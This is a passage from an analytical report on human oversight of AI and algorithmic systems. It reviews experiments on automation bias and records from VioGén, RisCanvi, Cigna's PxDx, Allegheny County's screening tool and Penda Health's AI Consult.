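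The experts abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one from the AI at a rate of about 7%, similar to the 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. Time pressure made these errors more serious, leaving the final estimates further from the truth, but did not make them more frequent. The AI still improved performance overall and offset some of the harm that time pressure did when the experts worked alone.

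A measure called the weight of advice helps to explain the larger errors. If I is a person's initial estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate, then the weight is:

(F − I) / (A − I)

A pathologist who first estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 40% has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. In a related statistical model, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate, and that its influence grew under time pressure. Giving half the weight to a good, independent adviser is sensible, but if the true figure is 20%, the pathologist's answer is 20 points too high, and under more time pressure it might have been 25 or 30 points too high.

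Experts with more professional experience relied less on the AI. Experts who felt more confident while using it relied on it more, so confidence is a poor sign that someone is checking properly.

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) gave participants 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded 82 student answers. That is about 15 seconds per answer, which is closer to the clinic's pace. Many tried to check every answer and found it ineffective and frustrating. Some preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer that the AI tended to grade badly. The study consisted of workshops with four groups of three people and did not measure how many errors they found, so it can't show that selective checking works better.

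### When errors are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This rare-target effect matters a great deal for reviewing AI output, because a good system makes few errors. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes the effect as well documented in research on human monitoring, where detection also declines the longer people watch. However, the paper is about language models and uses the finding only as a hypothesis, so it is weak support for any particular figure for clinicians.

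Part of the effect is rational. Suppose 60% of wrong results and 10% of correct ones look slightly odd to the reviewer. When half of all results are wrong, an odd-looking one has an 86% chance of being wrong, and the reviewer should override it. At the clinic's error rate of 5%, that chance is only 24%, and at 1% it is about 6%. If overriding a correct result does as much harm as accepting a wrong one, a sensible reviewer with no time to look again would accept the odd-looking results at both of these lower error rates, and would therefore miss errors that the same person would have caught when half the results were wrong.

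With more time, the reviewer could re-read the odd results. In the clinic there would be about 25 of them a day, including six of the ten errors. Re-reading them at five minutes each would take just over two hours, on top of the first quick look. As the software improves, the reviewer finds fewer errors per minute of re-reading.

Experience with a reliable system may also reduce reviewers' effort. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that people have less reason to try as AI becomes more accurate, so a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse joint decisions. He tested this with 181 professional recruiters who reviewed nearly 8,000 résumés.

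Alertness can fade within minutes. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, and some of its work contained defects with no outward sign. Participants fixed 12 of 24 such defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. These numbers are too small to give a reliable rate, but the typical gap between errors in the clinic is much longer, at about 19 correct results.

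Participants who missed a defect often remained highly confident, even after seeing the results of the previous round. Those who found one tended to have spent longer on the task.

All this affects the tests that Green wants agencies to run before they rely on reviewers. A supplier could save money by planting errors in half of the test cases, as Qazi's group did, but reviewers would probably catch a larger share of them than they would at work. To include 100 errors at the clinic's real error rate, the supplier would need 2,000 results, and splitting these into short shifts would hide any effect of fatigue.

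### Advice that discriminates

Under the AI Act, human oversight is meant to protect fundamental rights as well as health, so reviewers should also notice when a system treats people unfairly. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

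Members of the public first did timed sums and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The professionals then chose whom to "hire" or "lend to" from 12 pairs of these people, and earned more if the person they chose performed well. One group had no AI, a second saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from an AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, and warned the third group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

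The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, so the warning made no apparent difference. They did not follow either AI very closely, choosing the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time even when the difference was clear.

Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that they saw algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. The reviewers ignored much of the advice that would have earned them money, but the advice still changed whom they chose. Without AI, the professionals had somewhat favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the discriminatory AI turned it into a preference for men and also led people to favour Germans over Italians.

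EU Policy Lab (2025), in a summary for the Commission, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports this for people in an ordinary recruiter's position. However, participants were paid for picking strong performers, and the discriminatory AI was the better predictor of performance (about 91% accuracy against 85%). They were not asked to look for discrimination. Reviewers who were given that task, and no bonus for doing something else, might do better.

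In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for guidance on when to override an AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. An employer could meet both requests without hiring anyone.

### Hundreds of experiments at once

Experiments have had mixed findings on whether a person improves an AI's results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, so accuracy scores can be compared with, for example, error counts.

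People with AI did better than people alone (effect size g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The result depended heavily on which was stronger. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but adding people made the AI's results worse when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One set of experiments in the pool shows the pattern across two tasks, with the same design and equally accurate AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, the reviewers who most need the AI's help, such as a nurse who cannot read an X-ray, are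 the least able to check it.

Results vary widely around the averages. In the knee experiment, the software was more accurate than the trainees and the non-specialists, but they still improved on it. Perhaps they could recognise its errors because they had the patient's history and the scan, and understood both.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated the work in October by adding experiments on generative AI, such as chatbots. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction, which allowed the pool to grow to 420 papers and 1,955 results. People with AI still outperformed people alone (g = 0.53) but fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). A g of −0.35 would put the average combined result at about the 36th percentile of the better party's results alone.

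However, only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so the great majority of experiments on people and generative AI can't show whether the person improved on the machine. The data may also contain undetected errors, because each stage of the automated process was checked on a sample of only 30 papers.

In the update, giving people and AI separate parts of a task was associated with better results, whether the comparison was with people alone or with the better of the two. In 2024, only three experiments had divided the work this way, too few for a firm conclusion. The newer finding is a correlation, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, but it fits the clinic's situation well. A nurse who asks each patient about coughing and weight loss while the software reads the image adds information, whereas a nurse who is asked to approve the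 software's reading can add very little.

### Remedies for automation bias

*Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* (2026), a review of reviews, found that those reviews mostly recommend remedies for biases like these without compiling evidence on whether the remedies work. Some tests exist, but few were done under a heavy workload.

Reviewers who might be swayed by an AI's answer could commit to their own first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 American doctors and a version of GPT-4 that compared its own diagnoses with theirs and commented on the differences. Doctors who judged first scored 82%, and those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%. The difference was not statistically significant, but the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference of that size. Both groups beat the 75%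 that doctors scored with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from the score of either AI-assisted group.

On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who judged first. One reason may be that doctors who judged first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the AI seems to have copied those answers. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list, which was meant to be independent, contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A developer could prevent this by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's.

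Judging first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631, a difference that could be due to chance. An extra 57 seconds on each of 200 results would add more than three hours to the clinic's day. The larger burden is that a reviewer who judges first has to read every image from scratch, which is the 17 hours of work the clinic bought the software to avoid. Everett and colleagues also planted no errors and told doctors to put quality before quantity, so their trial measures how well doctors diagnose with a good AI. It doesn't test whether judging first protects patients when the AI is wrong, or whether reviewers would keep doing it when the clinic is busy.

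**Explanations.** Software can show why it reached a result, for example by highlighting part of an image. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in the 2026 update they were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. This is stronger evidence that explanations make AI useful than that they help people catch its errors, because an explanation that persuades people to follow the AI will raise their scores when the AI is right and lower them when it is wrong. An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine describes its writers' own experiment, in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* covers a survey experiment with 572 clinicians in 13 US states, whose researchers pointed out that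 regulators were recommending explanations with little evidence that they work. Explanations also take time to read, and a reviewer with only 18 seconds has no time for them.

**Confidence displays.** Showing the AI's confidence in each result also made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the knee experiment, clinicians saw the AI's confidence on every scan, in colour, and had been told to be careful when it was low. They did very well overall, but nearly half of the mistakes they made followed the AI's. The experiment had no comparison group without the display, so it can't show how much the display helped.

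A stronger version hides results that are likely to mislead, so that the reviewer decides unaided. The knee researchers estimated that this would have cut automation bias by 41.7%, but they did not test it on anyone. They calculated the figure by replacing clinicians' assisted answers on the risky scans with their unassisted ones. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a computer simulation, found that hiding results helped when people were better than the AI, while showing everything was preferable when the AI was better. The idea therefore suits a hospital with radiologists. In a clinic without one, hiding a result leaves the patient with no reading unless somebody elsewhere can provide it.

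In a hiring experiment that BrainFacts describes, it helped to show people candidates' scores on several factors instead of one overall rating, but telling them that they were responsible for the final decision did not help. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, found that how thoroughly people verified the AI's output affected the quality of their decisions. Unlike a reminder, a breakdown of scores gives a reviewer something to verify. It is also easy for a supplier to add, although several scores take longer to read than one, and neither source reports how much longer.

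These results bear on Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. The doctors in Pakistan had studied how AI goes wrong, the knee clinicians had seen examples of its mistakes, and the recruiters and bankers had a plain warning about discrimination. Bad advice still affected all of these groups. Awareness didn't remove the effect, but it may have reduced it. The studies can't show whether it did, because none included an unwarned group for comparison.

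**Training.** The same problem makes training hard to judge. In the study by Qazi's group, doctors who took the course and used GPT-4o scored 28 points higher than doctors who took the course but lacked the AI, so the gain came from the AI, perhaps helped by the course. A fair test would give trained and untrained reviewers the same flawed advice. Training does add no time to each case, but twenty hours of it would take the clinic's reviewer one working week at four spare hours a day, or four working weeks at one hour a day.

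Of these remedies, breaking the AI's reasoning into parts that a person can verify looks the most promising for a reviewer who is short of time, though the evidence is thin. Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's answer might suit a small number of difficult or high-risk cases. None of these remedies has been shown to work for a reviewer who has 18 seconds for each X-ray.

### From written cases to a waiting room

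In a written case, somebody has already taken the history, examined the patient and decided which test results matter. Everett and colleagues note that these are core parts of diagnosis that their trial left out. Using written cases probably makes the AI look better than it is, because the AI may have learned from many texts in the same format. It also removes the reviewer's best chance of catching an error. Hart could have noticed the dialysis catheter in a written case only if the author had mentioned it.

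Reviewers in experiments also differ from those in clinics. Doctors who volunteer for an AI experiment may like the technology more than their colleagues do. They know they are being studied, and they have no patients or relatives waiting and no reason to fear a lawsuit. Some of these differences would make real reviewers more careful and others less, so nobody can predict what will happen in a clinic by adjusting an experiment's result by a fixed amount. Trials with real patients, which researchers have run in Kenya and elsewhere, can settle some of this uncertainty.

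The length of a reviewer's job is harder to reproduce in an experiment. A participant in one of the diagnostic trials worked for about an hour and saw at most six cases. The clinic's reviewer would approve about 26,000 results in six months, nearly all of them correctly, and would rarely learn which approvals were wrong. To reproduce that, an experimenter would have to employ people for half a year to do a dull job. Welfare offices, hospitals and insurers already employ such people, and their computer systems have recorded what they did.

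## What records of systems in use show about overriding

Offices that use an automated system usually store both the system's output and the final decision. Anyone with access to these records can calculate the override rate, which is how often the two differ. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that advisers in Poland's job centres changed the algorithm's result in fewer than one case in 100.

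The algorithm sorted people into three profiles, based partly on a computer-based interview, and the profile determined what help they could apply for. According to HIIG, a Berlin research institute, one question about the main obstacle to returning to work offered 22 preset answers. The algorithm put 2% of people in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska conclude in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the algorithm shut many people out of employment programmes and left them no right of appeal.

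Advisers were formally allowed to change a profile, but doing so could add to their workloads and put them in conflict with managers who opposed overrides.

There was little reason to think the Polish profiling algorithm was accurate enough to justify an override rate below 1%. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found that it used unreliable data, misapplied a psychometric model and relied on a formula that its designers had fitted to their prior assumptions instead of their results. Nobody knows how many profiles were wrong, because nobody reassessed the people concerned. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis for the profiling in 2018, and the government abolished the profiling in 2019.

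### Police and prison staff in Spain

Spanish police have used the VioGén system since 2007 to estimate the risk that someone who has abused a partner will do so again. An officer fills in a form with the woman who reports the abuse, and a formula turns the answers into a risk score. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study in which officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases. The same figure appears in Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* and in The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), which may be repeating that study rather than confirming it.

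Lack of expertise explains the 95% better than lack of time does. These officers had more than 18 seconds per case, since reporting an assault sets off a process that takes at least a couple of hours. Close to 30,000 police officers and other agents had access to VioGén in 2018, but the specialist women and children's teams of the Guardia Civil, one of Spain's two national forces, had only 654 members the year before. The law behind VioGén had called for teams that included psychologists, social workers and forensic doctors. Spain set up several and then cut them back after the 2008 financial crisis.

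Officers learn in training to overrule the score when the evidence warrants it, and they can raise it by hand. Raising a low score can mean more work for their colleagues, because the police check on the woman discreetly from time to time at the lowest scores but may guard her house at the highest.

The police also send the score to prosecutors and judges. In 2018 a woman in Castellón reported her husband's threats, and the police rated the risk as low. Partly because of that rating, a judge refused to bar the husband from seeing their children, and seven months later he killed both children. The police and the judge had both formally considered the danger, but the judge was relying on the police, who had relied on the software.

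VioGén has some predictive value. Its developers measured an area under the curve (AUC) of between 0.658 and 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case in which the violence recurred had a higher score than a randomly chosen case in which it did not, so VioGén ranked roughly a fifth to a third of such pairs the wrong way round.

According to a leaked document, of 15 women killed in 2014 who had previously reported their attacker, 14 had been rated as low or "non-specific" risk. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the women who were not killed had the same ratings. If that share was also about 14 in 15, the ratings contained no information about who would be killed, and if it was higher, they contained a little.

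In March 2019 Spain added a separate calculation of homicide risk to VioGén. The number of cases rated extreme rose, and the number rated high almost doubled. The designers evidently thought the old version had rated many women's risk too low, and officers who kept 95% of its scores can't have corrected most of those ratings. As of August 2024 the government had published no comprehensive data on how well VioGén works and had refused to open the algorithm to outside audit, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Spain overhauled the system again in January 2025. Victoria Rosell, a judge and former government delegate on gender violence, said the system could be more accurate if it drew on health and education records.

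Prisons in Catalonia use the RisCanvi tool to estimate whether inmates will reoffend, and its ratings influence decisions on parole and temporary release. About 100 of the 750 people who work with the tool each day are "validators", who decide whether its rating is right and are free to disagree. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, says that the validators' rating matches the tool's "in 95% of cases, if not more". His figure is an estimate given in an interview, which is weaker evidence than a count. Disagreeing may feel risky, because a validator who lowers a rating would bear the blame alone if the inmate then attacked someone.

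Figures from a 2014 official report can be used to estimate roughly how many of RisCanvi's errors the validators could have corrected. The report gave RisCanvi a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 57%, counting a medium or high rating as a prediction that the inmate would reoffend. About 82% of those predictions were wrong, which implies that roughly 11% of inmates reoffended. Out of 1,000 inmates, 109 would reoffend, and RisCanvi would miss 25 of them and wrongly flag 383 others, for a total of 408 wrong predictions. If validators changed at most 5% of ratings, or 50, about 358 wrong predictions would remain even if every change were right.

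The calculation shows that the validators' review could have removed at most about an eighth of the errors, whatever its quality. It does not prove that the validators were careless, because a medium rating expresses a probability and no expert could have known which of the flagged inmates would stay out of trouble. The tool has also changed since 2014.

Euronews (2024) reports that the audit firm Dribia examined data from 2015 to 2020 and found no "serious discriminatory biases" by age, gender or nationality. Dribia did find that RisCanvi did not identify inmates under 30 who had been violent in prison as likely to reoffend. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, one of the tool's creators, objected to a separate audit by Eticas because it used data from 2015, before the tool's substantial revision. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that the Catalan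 government planned another update for 2025.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

The American health insurer Cigna has a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", that compares each claim with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna considers acceptable for each illness. PxDx is much simpler than the clinic's X-ray reader. When a claim doesn't match the list, the system sends it to one of Cigna's medical directors, who are doctors, to sign the denial.

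ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal documents that Cigna doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000, which would take about 40 hours at that rate but roughly five years of full-time work at five minutes per claim. A former Cigna doctor said that staff could "click and submit" 50 denials in ten seconds.

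Cigna's lawyers dispute this in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing. They call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and describe the process as a way to approve necessary care faster. They say medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy, and approved a denial only if they agreed with it. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the system, told ProPublica that PxDx cases were "not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that".

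Cigna says its doctors had full authority to reject a proposed denial. How often they did is unknown, because the spreadsheets that reporters saw counted only denials. Each doctor received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had handled, so stopping to open a patient's file would have made a doctor look slow. For other kinds of review, Cigna's dashboards allowed about four minutes. A later ProPublica article, reposted by the doctors' group PNHP, quotes Debby Day, then a medical director, as saying that colleagues told her they couldn't do the work properly in that time. Cigna threatened to fire Day.

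Before PxDx, denying a claim on medical grounds could cost a few hundred dollars in staff time, so Cigna paid many of the cheaper ones. The requirement for a doctor's review protected patients even when no doctor reviewed anything, because it made small claims not worth denying. PxDx removed that protection by letting a doctor sign thousands of denials at a time, though the requirement remained. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per claim.

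A denial can also be wrong even when it follows the list correctly. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, had a blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, and on appeal a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer who read the records overturned the decision seven months after the test.

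Patients sued Cigna in 2023. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California considered a rule that a medical director must decide what is medically necessary. It ruled that Cigna could not reasonably interpret the rule to let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At that stage the court had to assume that most of the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish that the reviews took 1.2 seconds. The court also found that three of the six plaintiffs, including the first named, had not had their claims denied through PxDx, and dismissed their challenges to its use. Under the timetable both sides proposed in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action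 would continue until March 2027.

### Four ways to override 5%

The legal scholar Martínez Cristóbal writes that VioGén and RisCanvi have led professionals to disregard their own judgement because of automation bias. That may be true, but a 5% override rate cannot prove it. With the symbols from the residual-error formula, the override rate is:

e·d + (1 − e)·f

The number of overrides alone is not enough to determine three unknowns. The table shows four different situations in which a reviewer in the invented clinic would override ten of the day's 200 results.

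| Situation | AI's errors | Right overrides | Wrong overrides | Errors after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI, perfect reviewer | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 (0%) |
| Good AI, hurried reviewer | 10 | 4 | 6 | 12 (6%) |
| Good AI, reviewer who picks at random | 10 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 19 (9.5%) |
| Poor AI, careful reviewer with too little time | 40 | 10 | 0 | 30 (15%) |

To tell these situations apart, the clinic would need to know how many of the ten overrides and how many of the 190 acceptances were right. The acceptances are much easier to neglect, because nobody complains about a result that both the software and the clinician considered normal. They also contain all 30 remaining errors in the fourth situation, and half of the remaining errors in the second and third.

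Frequent agreement with the software may also be harmless where people and software are about equally accurate. Castillo Ocaranza, a researcher who has studied the Catalan tool, considers it about as accurate as human experts and more lenient. If he's right, an override usually replaces one reasonable guess with another, so more overrides would not improve the prisons' decisions much.

### The hotline in Allegheny County

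The best evidence that reviewers can correct a system in use comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Its workers decide which reports of neglect or abuse the county should investigate. Since August 2016 they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20, which the Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculates from records of the family's past contact with welfare services, the courts and other agencies. If the score for a child's risk of being removed from home is 18 or more, the screen labels an investigation "mandatory", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case.

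Some time after the launch, the county discovered that database queries were wrongly returning zeros for some of the information used in the score, which made some families' scores too high or too low. Most of the errors were small. The county has since fixed the fault and let researchers study what had happened. Researchers could not ethically have introduced such errors deliberately in an experiment on real children.

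De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated what each score should have been and compared it with the score on the screen. Their data covered 11,802 reports between January 2015 and December 2017, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate and those about families already under investigation.

The workers did use the tool. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the launch, probably because it lacked the staff to investigate more, but it chose different reports after the launch. Among families whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

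Workers did not always obey it, however. They overrode 34% of all "mandatory" marks by not sending the case for investigation, and 43% of the marks that the fault had caused by mistake. They were even better at noticing families whose scores were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers sent almost 60% for investigation if the correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others.

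Those choices seem to have been good. A caseworker who visits the family decides whether it needs services. Among investigated families in the same band of scores, the county accepted more than half of those with understated scores for services, but only 15% of the others. Unlike the Polish and Spanish records, this evidence indicates whether the overrides were right as well as how many there were.

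Workers still sent 57% of the wrongly marked families for investigation, which can frighten parents who have done nothing wrong. The study also has weaknesses. Its "correct" score is only the tool's intended output, which could itself be wrong about a family. Some scores differed because information about the adults in a case had changed since the call, not because of the fault. And a county with too few investigators has to turn away some high-scoring families, so not every override meant that a worker thought the score was wrong.

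### What the hotline workers had

The workers could have overridden wrong scores without detecting the fault. Suppose a caller says that a small child has been alone in a flat for two days. The worker will send someone whatever the score is. If the fault has produced a score of 3, the record shows that the worker overrode a wrong score, even though the worker may have barely looked at it. The child is protected because the worker has separate information and is used to basing decisions on it.

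Hotline workers had information separate from the score, which is the clearest difference from the other systems. The score summarised government records, while the workers had also heard the call. They could open the records and find the correct entries where the tool had wrongly counted zero. The Spanish officer had a long conversation with the victim, but VioGén's score was largely a summary of that same conversation. An officer who missed something important would enter the wrong answer and then have no reason to doubt the result. According to ProPublica, Cigna's doctors saw no patient records.

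The hotline workers also had experience and time to look things up. They had made these decisions for years without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people hired after the launch would do as well. The reports in the study come to fewer than 25 a day for the whole hotline, compared with 200 a day for one person in the clinic.

| System | Departures from the output | Time | Authority | Cost of disagreeing |
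|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | Under 1% | Heavy workloads | Could change the profile, though some managers forbade it | Extra work, possible conflict with managers |
| VioGén | About 5% | Hours per report | Could raise the score | More protection work for the police |
| RisCanvi | 5% or less, by an official's estimate | Reassessment every six months | Free to disagree | Probably more personal blame if an inmate reoffends |
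| PxDx | Unknown | 1.2 seconds, which Cigna disputes | Could refuse to sign, according to Cigna | A slower monthly scorecard |
| Allegheny hotline | 34% of "mandatory" cases | Enough to consult records | Full, with approval to close "mandatory" cases | Asking a supervisor |

Requiring a supervisor's approval made disagreement harder, but workers still disagreed in a third of these cases. Moderate friction may not matter much when reviewers have good reasons of their own. But the five systems differ in too many ways to show which condition made the difference. De-Arteaga and colleagues offer their explanations as likely causes, based partly on talks with the county's staff, and call for controlled experiments to test them.

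For the clinic, the comparison supports sending each result to the nurse treating the patient, provided the nurse has time to think about it.

### Less time for the same examiner

None of these records isolates the effect of time. A study of American patent examiners comes closer, although they were reviewing inventors' applications, not an AI's output. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman used a natural experiment, in which review time changed without any researcher's involvement. The patent office expects senior examiners to work faster, so every promotion cuts the hours an examiner gets for the same kind of application. An examiner at the top of the scale gets about half as many hours as one at the bottom.

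Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through their promotions, which avoids simply comparing fast people with slow people, who might differ in many other ways. According to Naito's summary of the results in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), examiners with fewer hours searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid on average.

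Promoted examiners also have more experience, higher pay and often less supervision. But experience grows gradually, while the time allowance drops on the date of promotion, so a change in behaviour at that point is more likely to come from the lost hours. Experience should also make examiners better at finding earlier inventions, but these examiners searched less.

When time ran short, examiners erred towards granting applications, which takes less work than rejecting them because a rejection requires finding evidence and writing out the reasons. The direction of these mistakes matters for AI because accepting an AI's output is normally the easier answer for its reviewer too. The study's figures can't be applied to the clinic, because patent examiners spend hours on each case and the clinic's reviewer spends seconds. But the study suggests that cutting review time does damage well before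 the check becomes an obvious formality.

### How clinicians describe their own oversight

Computer records show that a clinician accepted a result but not why. The clinician may have agreed with it, failed to understand it or assumed that checking it was somebody else's job. Van Voorst looked for the reasons in roundtable discussions with 121 clinicians and 35 ethicists and engineers, held as part of a five-year EU-funded research project (*Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation*).

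The discussions showed that responsibility for decisions made with algorithms was unevenly shared, and that oversight worsened when clinicians lacked digital literacy, the skills to understand and question software. More time per case would do little to improve oversight by clinicians who think checking is someone else's job.

Training is the obvious response, but van Voorst's subtitle contrasts digital literacy with "professional strain", and the clinicians who most need training may have the least time to attend it. Naming a person responsible for each system takes fewer resources, though that person could become an easy one to blame if the hospital provides no time for the work.

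Roundtables can reveal problems that no log would contain, but they can't measure how many errors get through. People are also poor judges of their own reliance on software, as the interviews after the knee-scan experiment showed. The participants in van Voorst's discussions may likewise have described only the difficulties they noticed.

### What a log can prove

Records are most useful for showing what reviewers cannot have done. A reviewer who changes 5% of outputs cannot have corrected more than 5% of them, so if an independent study finds that 20% were wrong, at least 15% of all outputs were errors that the reviewer left uncorrected. Similarly, if Cigna's doctors really spent 1.2 seconds on a claim, that alone is enough to show that they did not read the patient's file.

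It is much harder to learn from a log whether a check works. The decision often changes the outcome that would reveal an error. If police guard a woman's house and her former partner stays away, the high score may have been right and the protection effective, or she may never have been in danger. In Allegheny County, caseworkers visited only the families that the hotline selected, so the study has no comparable information about the rest.

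Validators may agree with 95% of the RisCanvi ratings they see, but that figure excludes inmates who have no current rating. Ara reports that 7,302 inmates were involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022, and that 79% of them had no valid RisCanvi assessment at the time, either because staff had not yet done one or because the last one was more than six months old.

Causes are also hard to separate. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, point out that researchers who study a tool in real use cannot control how an organisation adopts it or what else changes at the same time. In Poland, better staffing might have led to more overrides, or the managers might have prevented them anyway.

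A failing check can make the software look better in the records. Naito notes that institutions respond only to the errors they detect. If the clinic's reviewer catches four of the day's ten errors, the log contains four corrections and the manager may worry about the software. If the reviewer tires and catches only one, the log contains one correction and the software appears to have improved.

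## What trials in understaffed clinics show

In the systems described so far, software produces an answer and a person checks it. At Penda Health, a private network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, a clinical officer examines the patient and decides what to do, and an AI tool called AI Consult checks the officer's notes for mistakes.

Clinical officers provide much of Kenya's primary care. They study for three years, complete a supervised internship, and then diagnose and prescribe without a doctor. One of them, Vyonne Njeri, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask.

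### A check on the clinician

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe what happens during a visit:

1. The officer fills in one part of the patient's electronic record, such as the symptoms, the diagnosis or the medicines, and clicks elsewhere.
2. The record system sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that doctors also used in the Pakistani trials.
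3. Within about three seconds, GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider.
4. Green means no concerns, and the officer sees a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern, and the officer sees a bell and can choose whether to open the message. Red means a possible danger to the patient, and the officer must acknowledge a pop-up before continuing.
5. The officer changes the plan or leaves it as it is. A change triggers another check, which may produce a different colour.

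Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then officers had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. It had to limit the number of red alerts, because officers who see too many start to ignore them. Penda therefore relaxed the tool's standard for gaps in the patient's history, though missing vital signs, such as temperature, still trigger a red alert.

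Njeri describes a yellow alert from a visit with a four-month-old boy who had a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold, but the alert flagged his high heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She listened with a stethoscope, heard a whoosh and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect. The alert was useful because Njeri could examine the boy and recognise what she heard, whereas GPT-4o had only the notes.

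### Fewer mistakes in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to about half of its officers, chosen at random within each clinic. Korom and colleagues used this rollout to compare 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which officers had the tool, looked for errors in the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

After the first month, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, in relative terms, than those without it. The published figures imply that about 29% of visits had a diagnostic error with the tool and 35% without it, while about 49% had a treatment error with the tool and 57% without it. These rates depend on the panel's judgments, and two doctors who read the same notes agreed on whether there was an error only modestly more often than chance would predict.

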